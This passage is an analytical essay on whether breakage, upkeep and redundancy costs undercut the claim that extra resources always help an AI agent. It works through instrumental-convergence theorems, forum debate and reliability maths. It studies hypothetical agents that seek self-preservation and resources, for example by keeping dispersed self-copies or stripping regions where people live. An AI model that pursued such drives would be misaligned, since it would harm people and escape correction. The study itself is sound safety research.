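# Can a highly capable agent engineer away breakage? Redundancy, repair and error correction in large resource holdings

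## The dispute: do resources always help an agent if they can break?

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate ones. A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, such as proving theorems or winning at chess, and an intermediate (or instrumental) goal is a means to it. Staying in operation is the standard example of an intermediate goal, because an agent that no longer exists cannot prove theorems or play chess. Gathering resources is another, since nearly every project goes better with more energy, computers or money. Writers on AI safety use the hypothesis to argue that an AI system with a harmless-looking goal could still come into conflict with people over land, power and raw materials.

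In its strongest form, the claim that resources help an agent has no upper limit, so an agent with a thousand power plants would still gain, or at least not lose, by adding another. One objection is that resources can break. An agent's *holding* is anything it controls and uses for its goals, including computers, data, factories, money and copies of itself. All of it is subject to *breakage*, meaning loss or malfunction through chance, wear or accident. The parts also depend on one another and need monitoring, so a very large holding might become a danger to its owner. Defenders of the claim answer that this is a problem only for weak agents. A *superintelligent agent*, one far more capable than any human or human organisation at nearly every task, could keep spares, place them far apart and repair whatever fails.

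### Where the claim comes from

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates the point with a robot whose only goal is to win chess games against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and it could use money to buy chess books and tutoring. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid theft, so breaking into computers and robbing banks would be sensible ways to get these resources.

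Omohundro considered breakage. He expected such agents to harden themselves physically, to store their data redundantly and with error detection, and to spread data and copies of themselves across different places, because damage is usually local. On this view, breakage gives an agent another reason to gather resources, because it needs them to make spares. He did not estimate how many resources these precautions would take.

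### A model in which resources never hurt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined Omohundro's claim into the instrumental convergence thesis, but the arguments stayed informal until Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

The universe in the model consists of a finite number of separate regions. At every time step each region is in some state, and the agent chooses one action for each region. That action and the region's present state fix its next state. Actions can require resources: the agent divides its pool among the regions, and what it sends to a region determines what it can do there. (Halting is always possible and costs nothing.) An action may use resources up, return them or produce new ones. The term "resource" covers energy and matter, and also machines, techniques and whatever an agent needs in order to reach a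 distant region. From one step to the next the pool follows a simple rule:

next pool = resources left unallocated + resources that the regions give back

Whatever the agent leaves idle therefore passes to the next step untouched. It does not rust, leak or go missing.

For each plan, the agent scores the final state of every region and adds up the scores. It adopts the plan with the highest total. If every possible state of a region has the same score, the agent is indifferent to that region. People might live in such a region, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether the agent would leave it alone.

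Their central device is the "cheap lunch", a plan for one region in which every action gives back at least the resources it took, and at least one action yields something new. Their example is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and later returns it. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it uses only resources that those plans leave free.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best overall plans, then at least one best plan extracts new resources from the region. The proof adds the lunch to the existing plan. Every action in the lunch returns what it took, so at each step the agent has at least the resources it had before and can still do everything it planned elsewhere. Its total score does not change. If the new resources also make possible a plan elsewhere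 that scores higher than anything the agent could do without them, then every best plan takes resources from the region. This holds even for an agent that cares about the region, provided the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The informal argument behind the theorems is that resources add to what an agent can do and take nothing away, so they are "never detrimental". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states the condition under which this is correct: the larger set of options must include every old option, each worth as much as before and requiring nothing extra from the agent.

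Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the result with a toy universe of bits. Each region is a row of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At every step the agent may burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It may also spend a unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or back. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions counting for more than others. Suppose one region has a weight of zero and the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has cells. Every best plan then burns all the bits in the zero-weight region, or all but one. If two unburnt bits remained there and a 0 remained elsewhere, the agent could raise its score by burning one of the two and using the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If the region does have some weight, the agent still leaves at most one 0 in it, and burns the other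 bits or sets them to 1. In this universe, a 1 stays a 1 until the agent changes it, and stored energy lasts indefinitely.

When they turn to the real world, Benson-Tilsen and Soares consider the resources an agent uses to acquire more. An agent with no interest in people would spare the places where they live only if stripping those places used more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, given that a square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules more in biomass. They do not discuss the resources the agent would need to keep what it has taken, and they do not list decay among the limitations of their model. The limitations they do acknowledge are that an agent which literally maximises expected utility would have to be more or less omniscient, and that their agent stands outside the environment it acts on, so its own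 death fits awkwardly into the model.

Philosophers have mostly attacked the argument on grounds other than breakage. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He remarks that money would serve many of his own aims, but he still would not rob a bank. In an earlier paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, he adds that designers could simply give a large weight to the region where people live. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but notes that the 2016 theorems rest on special rules about regions and about how resources generate more resources. These are largely doubts about what agents will want, or about how far the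 theorems generalise. Breakage calls into question whether more resources always serve an agent's own goals, even if the agent has no scruples.

### Neyer's objection

Mark Neyer, who had worked on the reliability of Google's data centres, raised that question on the discussion forum LessWrong in April 2022. In *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, Neyer (2022) accepts that the theorems follow from the model but objects to three of its simplifications: the agent knows everything about the universe, it exists apart from the resources it deploys, and those resources never decay.

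He thinks each of these is harmless alone. Ignorance by itself is only a lack of information, a resource the agent can acquire like any other. An agent made of its own resources is in no danger as long as they never wear out and it knows the state of the whole world. Decay would at most slow the growth of an agent with perfect knowledge.

Without the three simplifications, parts fail at random. Some are parts of the agent itself, such as processors, memory chips, cooling pumps and network cables. Others are the sensors it uses to learn about the world and its own condition, so a failure can go unnoticed. Neyer imagines a probe in a distant region whose gas sensor broke after a few weeks. The agent still trusts the readings and plans to extract huge amounts of gas from an empty hole. Each new acquisition gives the agent more to monitor and maintain, and makes it harder to tell which things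 around it support it and which it can safely take apart.

Neyer proposes replacing the 2016 model with a directed acyclic graph, a diagram of points and arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. The points are resources and the arrows are dependencies. For example, the agent's reasoning depends on processors, which depend on power equipment. The agent's map of the world is also a resource, and consulting it takes time and energy. Every turn, each resource has some chance of breaking or working incorrectly. Neyer concludes that an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the range of human abilities or more) might be very gentle towards its surroundings, including the people who maintain its hardware, to avoid killing itself by accident. He adds that an AGI would also face danger if it copied itself, because two copies might each decide that the other was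 faulty.

Neyer's graph is only a sketch, and he assigns no failure rates and proves no theorem about it. He does show that the claim that resources are "never detrimental" no longer follows once they decay and need monitoring, but whether there is a size beyond which a holding harms its owner remains open. The graph's design also biases the outcome. If every arrow means "needs", each added part is another whose failure can bring down whatever depends on it, and no arrow can show that either of two parts will do. A graph without loops also cannot directly represent a factory that makes the chips that run it. *Self-repair*, in which an agent detects and replaces its own failed parts without outside help, involves the same kind of loop.

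### The replies

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, commented under Neyer's post that he was not really convinced by the argument. He tended to think he could solve most of the problems it raised if he were an AGI. For instance, he might not fully trust copies of himself, but he would trust them far more than the rest of the world. He asked for the strongest case that an AGI would run a significant risk of breakdown until it had invented some particular capability, and whether nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) was the only realistic way to avoid that risk.

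Donald Hobson, another commenter on Neyer's post, allows that the fragile machine Neyer describes might fit an AGI when it first starts up, and that relying on human-made chips would initially be a weakness. He expects the agent to fix that weakness quickly. His mature AGI is made of nanomachines far better than anything in biology, with several backups for everything and very good self-repair. It estimates its chance of a breakdown at around 10⁻⁴⁰ and can lower that further with more defences. Hobson does not derive this figure. He doesn't say how many copies there would be, how often a single part would fail or how the repairs would work.

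Aaro Salosensaari objected that saying "I can easily imagine" the agent solving a problem relies on many unstated assumptions. A second copy in the same data centre uses the same electricity and processors, and a copy somewhere else needs another data centre. To manage without people, the agent would need a model of the economy that keeps a data centre running, including chip factories, and acting on a flawed model could wreck what it depended on. Keeping copies faithful to one goal also looks much like the alignment problem, making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, which LessWrong readers usually consider hard. Salosensaari does not claim that an AGI would fail at any of this, only that someone has to argue that it would succeed.

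One reader of Neyer's follow-up post, *You are Underestimating The Likelihood That Convergent Instrumental Subgoals Lead to Aligned AGI*, came closer to supplying an argument. The reader suggested that an AGI that had to run for ten years without maintenance could keep a large share of its disk drives idle as spares and store more than three copies of its data. Silicon chips, the hardest components to make, are also less likely to fail than fans, capacitors and spinning disks. This is still far from 10⁻⁴⁰, but the reader did specify the parts, the time period and the method.

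### What a figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ depends on

In reliability engineering, a *failure rate* is, in its simplest form, the probability that one part fails in a given period. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, defines it more strictly as the rate at which the units still working are failing at a given instant. For most products this rate starts high, falls, stays level for years and rises again as materials wear out. Failures are *independent* when the failure of one part does not make another part more likely to fail. *Redundancy* means keeping more copies or parts than the job requires, so that some can fail without loss of function.

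Neyer's worry can be put in numbers using what engineers call the series model, in which a system works only if all of its parts do. If the parts fail independently, the system's chance of surviving is the product of theirs. A system of a thousand parts, each with a 99.9% chance of lasting the year, has a 37% chance of lasting the year itself. With ten thousand such parts, the chance is below one in twenty thousand.

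NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"* also describes the parallel model, in which the system can survive the failure of one or more components. If one working copy is enough, the system's chance of failure is the product of the copies' chances of failure. If each copy has a 1% chance of failing, two copies have one chance in 10,000 of both failing, and twenty copies have one chance in 10⁴⁰ of all failing. Other arrangements fall in between, such as a system that needs any three of its five parts, or one that keeps its spare switched off until something breaks. Adding parts can therefore make a system more or less reliable, depending on how they are arranged.

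So Hobson's number is easy to reach in theory, with twenty mediocre copies and no nanotechnology or repair. But multiplying the copies' failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If there is one chance in a billion that a single event disables all twenty, the risk of losing everything is at least one in a billion, however many copies the agent adds within reach of that event. Testing could not confirm the number either. As NIST points out, the more reliable a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures that would prove it, and nobody could watch enough machines for long enough to observe a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰. The number would have to come from a model that assumes independence.

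### Survival and net return

In reply to his critics, Neyer accepted that an AGI could solve many of these problems. He asked which solution would take the fewest resources, what risks the agent would run in building it, and how much further the agent would get if it used the same power directly for its goals. Hobson's figure concerns whether an agent can make its own survival nearly certain. Neyer was now asking about *net return*, meaning how much an extra holding advances an agent's goals after accounting for breakage, upkeep and coordination.

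An agent can protect its holdings from loss without gaining from adding to them, and the reverse is also possible. A company that keeps its records on five continents will almost certainly never lose them, but it may still lose money on its next data centre. A shipping firm whose vessels often sink can profit from every new ship and still go bankrupt in a bad year. "Never detrimental" is a claim about net return, so even a proof of Hobson's figure would not establish it, because the copies, inspections and repairs draw on the same pool of resources as everything else. A proof that holdings beyond some size bring no net gain would not mean that the agent was fragile or gentle, only that it might stop expanding.

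When the extra holding is a spare, the questions overlap, because its benefit is the risk it removes. In the example where each copy has a 1% chance of failing, the second copy cuts the risk of total loss by almost a full percentage point, and the third cuts it by about a hundredth of a point. The twentieth cuts it by roughly one chance in 10³⁸, but takes as much upkeep as the second.

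## Spare copies, dispersion and prompt replacement

Adding parts to a holding can make it more fragile or safer, depending on whether it needs all of them or only one. If each of n parts fails independently with probability p, a holding that needs every part survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as n grows. If any one part is enough, the chance of losing everything is pⁿ, which also falls as n grows, so the holding becomes safer. Real holdings combine the two arrangements. A data centre needs electricity, cooling and a network connection to run, but it may have thousands of interchangeable servers.

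### Where to put the spares

The earlier example of a machine with a thousand essential parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing during the year, has a 37% chance of lasting the year. Suppose its owner can afford a thousand more parts. If the owner uses them to build a second complete machine, the chance that at least one machine survives is 60%. If the owner instead installs a duplicate of each part inside the original machine, a pair fails only if both parts do, which has a probability of one in a million. The chance that all thousand pairs survive the year is then about 99.9%.

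Both options use two thousand parts. One failure in each of two complete machines stops both, while two failures in a machine with twinned parts do harm only if they hit the same pair. The owner would need about fifteen complete machines to match the twinned machine's chance of survival. The drawback of twinning is that something has to switch in each spare when its partner fails. If each pair's switch has a one in 10,000 chance of jamming and disabling the pair, the machine's chance of survival drops back to about 90%.

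By the same arithmetic, a machine of a million parts, all twinned, has only a 37% chance of working. A third copy of every part raises that to 99.9%, and a machine of a billion parts needs four copies of each to reach the same figure. Each thousandfold increase in size therefore requires one more copy of every part. Neyer is right that size weakens a holding whose parts are all essential, but as long as failures are independent, the number of copies of each part needed to offset this grows only with the logarithm of the size.

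Spares give even more protection when they are interchangeable. Lecture notes from Auburn University describe a system that needs any three of its seven units, each with a 97.5% chance of working. The system fails about once in five million trials. Much of this reliability comes from pooling the units. With six units arranged as three fixed pairs, the system would fail about once in 530 trials, compared with about once in 180,000 if it could run on any three of the six.

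Larger holdings also need proportionally fewer pooled spares. To keep three units running with a one-in-five-million risk of falling short, the owner needs four spares. To keep a thousand running at the same level of risk, the owner needs fewer than sixty, because the share of units that fails in a given period varies much less in a large group than in a small one. This counts against the idea that large holdings are harder to protect. The saving applies only to units of the same kind, however, since a spare server cannot replace a burned-out transformer.

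### How many copies indefinite survival takes

These figures cover a single year or a single trial. Over longer periods, small risks add up. If an agent keeps three copies of something, each with a 10% chance of being destroyed in a given year, and replaces losses at the end of each year, it has a 0.1% chance each year of losing all three. It will more likely than not lose all three in the same year at some point within 700 years. More generally, an agent with a fixed number N of copies survives t years with probability (1 − pᴺ)ᵗ, which goes to zero as t increases, for any N.

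Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong prove in *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (2012) that an agent can have a non-zero chance of never losing all its copies if their number keeps growing. The growth can be very slow: the number of copies need only increase with the logarithm of time, at a fast enough logarithmic rate.

An example shows why. Let each copy have a 10% chance of being destroyed in a year, and let the number of copies in year t be

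N(t) = 2 + log₅(t), rounded up

The agent has two copies in the first year, three in years 2 to 5, four in years 6 to 25, five in years 26 to 125, and so on. Each stage ends five times as late as the one before. After a billion years, the agent has 15 copies.

In the first year, the chance of losing both copies is 1%. In each of the next four years, the chance of losing all three is 0.1%, which makes 0.4% for the stage. The stage after that lasts twenty years at 0.01% a year, or 0.2% in all, and the following hundred years add 0.1%. Each new stage is five times as long as the one before it, but the yearly risk is ten times lower, so the risk per stage keeps halving. The sum of all the stages, continued forever, is 1% + 0.4% + 0.2% + 0.1% + … = 1.8%. The agent therefore has a better than 98% chance of never losing its last copy. (Without the rounding up, the total is about 2.9%.)

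Whether eventual loss is certain depends on how quickly the agent adds copies. If it added one only each time its age increased tenfold, each stage would last ten times as long as the previous one but carry a tenth of the annual risk, so every stage would contribute the same risk of loss, about 0.9%. Over infinitely many stages, loss would be certain, although the agent would still have a better than 90% chance of reaching a billion years.

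The general proof follows the same lines. If N(t) = logₐ(t), the risk in year t is

p^(logₐ t) = t^(logₐ p)

The exponent is below −1 exactly when a is smaller than 1/p, and the risks of all future years then have a finite sum. After some year, the remaining risks must therefore add up to less than one, so an agent that survives to that year has a positive chance of surviving forever. It also has a positive chance of getting that far, since only finitely many years come before. With p = 10%, any base below ten works, which is why five succeeds and ten fails.

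As Sandberg and Armstrong acknowledge, the theorem assumes that the fates of the copies are independent, which they call "a very hard problem" in practice, and that the agent replaces lost copies much faster than it loses them. If the risk of losing every copy at once does not fall towards zero over time, indefinite survival is impossible however many copies there are.

Space also limits the number of copies. Nothing travels faster than light, so the agent can only use material inside a sphere that expands at light speed, and the number of copies can grow at most as the cube of time. That is much faster than the logarithmic growth required. But the universe's expansion is accelerating, so distant galaxies will eventually be out of reach and the number of copies will stop growing. The agent therefore cannot secure survival literally forever, though Sandberg and Armstrong expect a sensible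 backup policy to give a good chance of survival for the foreseeable future.

For any finite period, a fixed number of copies is good enough. An agent that kept 15 copies from the start would have a risk of about one in a million over the first billion years, compared with nearly 2% on the growing schedule. The growing schedule would save only 2% of the upkeep over that period, because it reaches 14 copies after about 49 million years. Most of its risk comes from the first few years, when there are only two or three copies, so an agent that starts with enough resources for 15 has little reason to wait.

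The logarithm gives the number of copies the agent holds at any one time, but not the number it has to make. On the schedule above, the agent adds 13 copies to its original two over a billion years. It also loses and replaces around 1.5 billion copies in that time, because it loses a tenth of its holdings each year. If the copies are computer files, replacing them takes little effort, provided that working hardware is available to hold them. If they are power stations, the agent needs an industry that can build 1.5 billion of them, along with the builders and materials to supply it. Sandberg and Armstrong conclude that a drastic reduction in long-term risk does not necessarily take enormous resources. That is true of the number of copies that exist at one time, but not always of the total effort needed to replace them.

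A capable agent might also get better at protecting each copy, so that the risk falls over time. Sandberg and Armstrong find that if the yearly risk to each copy declines in inverse proportion to time, a single backup is enough for a non-zero chance of lasting forever. If the risk declines faster than that, the original might survive indefinitely with no backup. A fixed number of copies is therefore certain to be lost eventually only if the risk to each copy stops falling at some level above zero. The agent can improve its copies or add more, whichever takes fewer resources.

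### How quickly the agent replaces what it loses

In the yearly model, lost copies are replaced at the end of the year. In practice, replacement takes anywhere from seconds to years, and this delay matters as much as the number of copies.

Consider two copies, each with a failure rate λ, and a repair rate μ, so that a copy lasts 1/λ years on average and takes 1/μ years on average to replace. Call T₂ the mean time until both are gone, starting with both working, and T₁ the same time starting with only one. With two working copies, the first failure comes after 1/(2λ) years on average, which leaves one:

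T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁

With one copy working, either it fails or the agent replaces its partner. One of these happens after 1/(λ + μ) years on average, and with probability μ/(λ + μ) it is the replacement, which returns the agent to the start:

T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + [μ/(λ + μ)] × T₂

Solving the two equations gives

T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²)

Suppose a copy lasts five years on average, roughly the working life of a disk drive. Without repair, two copies last 7.5 years on average, only 50% longer than one. If the agent takes an average of a week to replace a failed copy, the pair lasts about 660 years on average, and if it takes a day, about 4,600 years. The pair lasts this long because it is in danger only while one copy is missing. One of the two copies fails about every two and a half years, and the chance that the other fails before a one-day repair is finished is about one in 1,800.

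The table gives the mean number of years until every copy has failed, when each copy lasts five years on average. It includes figures for three copies, calculated in the same way, assuming the agent can replace several copies at once.

| Copies | No replacement | Replaced after half a year | Replaced after a week | Replaced after a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 660 | 4,600 |
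| 3 | 9.2 | 230 | 115,000 | 5.6 million |

Two copies with replacement after a day last about twenty times as long as three copies with replacement after half a year. An agent that took half a year to replace each copy would need five copies to outlast the two. When repairs are fast, the formula for two copies is close to μ/(2λ²), so halving the repair time doubles the life of the pair, and doubling the life of each copy quadruples it. With three copies, halving the repair time quadruples the life of the set. Faster replacement therefore helps more when there are more copies, and extra copies help little if replacement is slow.

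The agent can't repair a fault until it detects it. A dead server is easy to detect, but a damaged file on a rarely used disk can go unnoticed until someone tries to open it, like the broken gas sensor in Neyer's example. If the agent checks its copies once a year, a hidden fault goes undetected for half a year on average. In the table, that delay cuts the average time until both copies are lost from 4,600 years to 32.5, and raises the probability of losing both within fifty years from about 1% to 79%.

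*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Mary Baker and colleagues, 2006) extended the standard two-copy model to distinguish visible faults from hidden ones and to allow one fault to make another more likely. In this model, the measures that did most to preserve data over long periods were finding hidden faults quickly, automating repairs so that they become faster and cheaper, and making the copies more independent.

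A superintelligent agent should excel at the first two of these. It could check its data continuously, never lose interest and begin a repair within seconds. The reply to Neyer is strongest here, and it doesn't need nanotechnology. Independence, however, depends on the world around the copies as well as on how attentive their owner is.

### Copies far apart

*Dispersion* means placing copies far enough apart that one local event, such as a fire or a flood, cannot destroy them all. Omohundro noted that most damage is local, so dispersion is the most direct way to make the copies' failures closer to independent.

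Keeping copies in different places and replacing lost ones quickly can make total loss unlikely even over a billion years. Suppose an agent keeps one copy at each of five sites around the Earth, and each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its copy, or about one loss every three years. That is pessimistic for a well-run data centre. If the agent notices and replaces each lost copy within a day, it loses everything only if all five sites fail on the same day, which has a probability of 0.001⁵, or 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, or 3.65 × 10¹¹ days, the total risk is therefore about 0.04%.

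The estimate is very sensitive to the delay in replacing lost copies. If the agent checks and replaces its copies only once a week, each site has a 0.7% chance of failing between checks, and the chance of lasting a billion years falls to about 42%. With monthly checks it is practically zero. The agent could compensate by adding sites. Ten sites with monthly checks do better than five with daily checks, but they need twice the storage. Even with five sites and daily checks, the agent replaces about 1.8 billion lost copies over the period, and the sites need electricity and new hardware throughout. Keeping whole copies also doesn't correct single bits that flip inside each of them, which requires a separate remedy.

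The estimate also assumes that the sites fail independently. If an event disables all five together once every ten million years on average, the agent should expect a hundred such events in a billion years.

### Whether anyone can check such figures

Data storage engineers have been sceptical of numbers like these. David Rosenthal, one of Baker's co-authors, who worked on digital preservation at Stanford University's libraries, set what he thought was a modest target of a 50% chance of keeping a petabyte (a million gigabytes) undamaged for a century. *Bit Preservation* (Rosenthal, 2010) models each bit as a radioactive atom with a small constant chance of flipping. Each bit would need a half-life of 8 × 10¹⁷ years to meet the target, about 60 million times the age of the universe.

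Rosenthal then asks how anyone could confirm that a storage system met this standard. One could watch a thousand one-petabyte systems for a year. If they only just met the standard, a handful of the 8 × 10¹⁸ bits would flip, and the equipment that compared the data with the original would have to make less than one error in 10¹⁹ comparisons. He concludes that no affordable experiment could produce an answer in time to be useful. Moving the data to new machines every five years does not relax the requirement, because the number of bits at risk and the length of time stay the same, and the moves can introduce errors of their own.

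Manufacturers quoted impressive reliability figures. Sun Microsystems gave one storage product a mean time to data loss of 2.4 million years, while its terms and conditions disclaimed liability for any loss. Rosenthal points out that such a mean is compatible with some very early failures. If three of ten machines lost data in their first year, four after 2.4 million years and three after 4.8 million, the mean would be about right. The mean also doesn't account for how much data each failure destroys. He compares a petabyte system that loses everything once in a million years with one that loses a kilobyte once in a thousand years. The second fails a thousand times as often but on average loses a billion times less data.

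Figures of this kind come from models, and Rosenthal lists what the models of his time left out. They treated disk failures as independent, although every measurement of real failures had found correlations. They assumed that software had no bugs, although studies had found bugs that could destroy data in every system they examined. They also left out human error, which reportedly caused three-quarters of the data losses at the San Diego Supercomputer Center over twenty years. Large users replaced their disks two to four times as often as the vendors' figures implied, though some of the replaced disks turned out not to be at fault. Since the omissions mostly make storage look safer than it is, Rosenthal treats the models' results as the lowest rate of loss to expect.

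Some of these problems would trouble a superintelligent agent less. It might write much better software, and it would not have tired operators. It could also learn from near misses. If it had five sites that each failed on one day in a thousand, it would see a failure about every 200 days and could soon estimate the failure rate well. If the sites were independent, two should fail on the same day only about once in 270 years, so a double failure in the first decade would strongly suggest that they share a weakness.

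The reverse inference is much weaker. A century without a double failure is compatible with an event that destroys all five sites once in ten thousand years, and such an event is practically certain to happen over a billion years. Greater intelligence would not give the agent a longer record to observe. The agent would have to rule out such events by understanding their causes, such as earthquakes, solar storms or a design flaw shared by all five sites. It could be far better at this than people are, but its 99.96% would still come from a model whose reliability depends on how complete its list of causes is.

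### What duplication costs as a holding grows

Rosenthal also gives three reasons why methods that work for a small collection fail for a large one. A copy of a larger collection costs more, so its owner can afford fewer of them. Fewer kinds of equipment can hold it, so more of the copies end up on the same technology and are less independent. And each check takes longer, so the owner checks less often. The calculations above depend on the number of copies, their independence and the speed of repair, and all three get worse as the collection grows if the budget does not grow in proportion.

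A fire in South Korea is an example of the first of these. On 26 September 2025, workers at the National Information Resources Service, a government data centre in Daejeon, were moving lithium-ion batteries out of a server room to keep them away from the servers. According to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), the work had passed through a chain of subcontractors to two unlicensed firms, which did not properly cut the power first. A battery caught fire, the server room burned out, and all 709 government systems in the building went offline. It took 95 days to restore them all.

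Most of the systems destroyed in the fire had some kind of backup. One exception was G-Drive, an online store where civil servants kept their working documents, with about 30 gigabytes of space each. The fire permanently destroyed its 858 terabytes of data. Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*, reports the interior ministry's explanation that the system's "large-capacity, low-performance" design had not allowed for an outside backup. An official quoted in BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* said G-Drive was too large to have one. 김 (2026), in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공”*, reports that state auditors later found the centre had left both G-Drive and the National Fire Agency's big-data files out of its backups because the data were bulky and unstructured. The fire agency's files were also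 permanently lost. Final versions of many reports on G-Drive survived in a separate system for official documents.

Size was a poor technical reason for not backing up G-Drive. Its 858 terabytes would fit on 43 disks of 20 terabytes each, and large internet companies store thousands of times as much, with several copies. A managed backup costs more than the bare disks, but a government could easily afford one. Size did make a second copy expensive relative to the value that anyone placed on the contents, which were mostly drafts and working papers. People naturally leave bulk data unprotected when it has little value per gigabyte, and such data tends to make up more of a collection as it grows.

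The auditors' other findings show that copies alone are not enough. For 237 of the 709 systems, the centre kept the original and the backup in the same server room. Only 54 systems had disaster recovery, meaning a prepared way of restarting them after a catastrophe, and the centre used it for just seven of them after the fire. Avoiding these failures would have been cheap, and a competent agent would presumably have done so. The fire is therefore weak evidence about what such an agent could achieve, though it shows what an owner with a limited budget leaves out.

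The government's response is more informative because by then it knew how much the failure had cost. The auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won, including lost working time and the cost to citizens. *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), a plan from the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회), budgets 212 billion won for 2026 to run 13 systems live at two sites at once, about 16 billion won each. It budgets another 94 billion won for continuously updated copies of the data of 121 other systems, about 0.8 billion won each. After a disaster, a system running at two sites should be back within an hour, while those with only their data copied would take days to restart on other servers. Quick recovery thus costs about twenty times as much per system as copying the data, though the comparison is rough because the systems differ in size.

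Together the two programmes cost less than the fire did, so the earlier neglect seems to have been a poor financial choice, but this doesn't mean the government should run every system at two sites. The committee sorts public systems into four grades. Of the 8,207 systems still awaiting protection in its plan, 109 are in the highest grade and would run at two sites. Nearly 90% are in the lowest grade and would get only a backup copy stored elsewhere. In October 2026, the interior ministry planned two-site operation for 76 top-grade systems out of about 15,000 public systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

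The committee's records also include a remark from the ministry that recovery time can come close to zero if the second site is within 50 kilometres of the main one, which is a reason not to place the sites far apart. Nearby sites can more easily stay identical from moment to moment, but they share more disasters. A site on another continent survives almost anything that happens in Daejeon, but its copy will tend to lag slightly behind.

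An agent could grade its holdings in the same way. If it kept fifteen copies of the most important 1% of its data, such as its goals, its own program and the designs of its machines, and one copy of the rest, it would need only 14% more storage than an agent with no spares. Its survival might then be very secure, while most of what it owned continued to break at the ordinary rate. The next warehouse of servers it acquired would probably belong to the lightly protected majority. Losing that warehouse would not endanger the agent, but the agent would have to expect to lose it eventually when deciding whether to build it.

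## Error correction and computing with unreliable parts

Information is the easiest kind of holding to protect, so an agent can lose a warehouse of servers without losing the data on them. A copy of a file is as good as the original, takes little time to make and uses almost no material. The agent can compare two copies bit by bit to check that they match. Because a bit has only two permitted values, the agent can restore a damaged file exactly, whereas a repaired turbine blade only comes close to its original condition.

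*Error correction* means storing or computing with extra information so that a machine can find and reverse errors. It guards against small faults inside a copy that still seems to work.

### Voting on a bit

When a disk dies, its owner knows which copy is gone, so one surviving copy is enough to restore the data. A flipped bit looks like any other bit, so if two copies disagree, the agent can't tell which is wrong. With three copies, it can take the majority value and overwrite the odd one out.

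Suppose each copy flips with probability p between votes, independently of the others. The majority of three is wrong if two or all three of them flip, which has a probability of

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³

If p is 1%, the vote goes wrong about once in 3,400 times with three copies, once in 100,000 with five, and once in three million with seven. The risk falls exponentially as the agent adds copies, but storing seven bits to keep one is wasteful.

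A code needs fewer extra bits if each one helps protect several data bits. Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, devised a code that protects four data bits with three check bits. The check bits occupy positions 1, 2 and 4 of the seven, and the data bits occupy the rest. Check bit 1 is set so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 contain an even number of 1s. Check bit 2 does the same for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, and check bit 4 for positions 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit in position 6 later flips, the groups for check bits 2 and 4 will each contain an odd number of 1s, while the group for check bit 1 will still contain an even number. Adding 2 and 4 gives 6, the position of the error.

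Hamming's code stores four data bits in seven bits, while storing each data bit three times takes twelve. At a 1% error rate, Hamming's code fails about once in 490 blocks and triple storage about once in 840, so the code is slightly less reliable but takes much less space.

### Shannon's theorem

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Claude Shannon proved how far such savings can go. His noisy-channel theorem applies to any channel that carries messages imperfectly, including a disk, which carries data from the time it is written to the time it is read. Each channel has a capacity, measured here in data bits per stored bit. If the agent stores data at a rate below the capacity, it can make the probability of error as small as it likes by using a suitable code with long enough blocks. Above the capacity, no code can do this.

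If each bit flips independently with probability p, the capacity is

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 1% this is 0.92, so about 9% extra storage is enough for any target, however strict. With plain repetition, every stricter target requires more copies. Long blocks help because their errors are predictable. In a block of a million bits, close to 10,000 will flip, and a code that can correct slightly more than that will almost never fail.

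The theorem assumes that the agent knows how noisy the channel is and that the machines that encode and decode the data work correctly. In its simplest form, it also treats errors as independent. It proves that good codes exist without showing how to construct them, though engineers have since found codes that come close to the limit.

In storage, noise also increases the longer the data sit untouched. As flips accumulate, p approaches 50%, where the capacity is zero and the bits carry no information about what the agent wrote. The agent must therefore read and rewrite its data before too many errors build up. The computer scientist Péter Gács (1986) makes the same point about computers built from unreliable parts, where stored information decays unless the machine actively maintains it.

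### A petabyte for a billion years

Lukas Finnveden has estimated how much redundancy such maintenance takes over very long periods. He co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, with Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. It examines how long institutions run by AI could last. His estimate starts from an error rate for computer memory of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day. Once a day, the system compares the copies of each bit and resets them all to the majority value.

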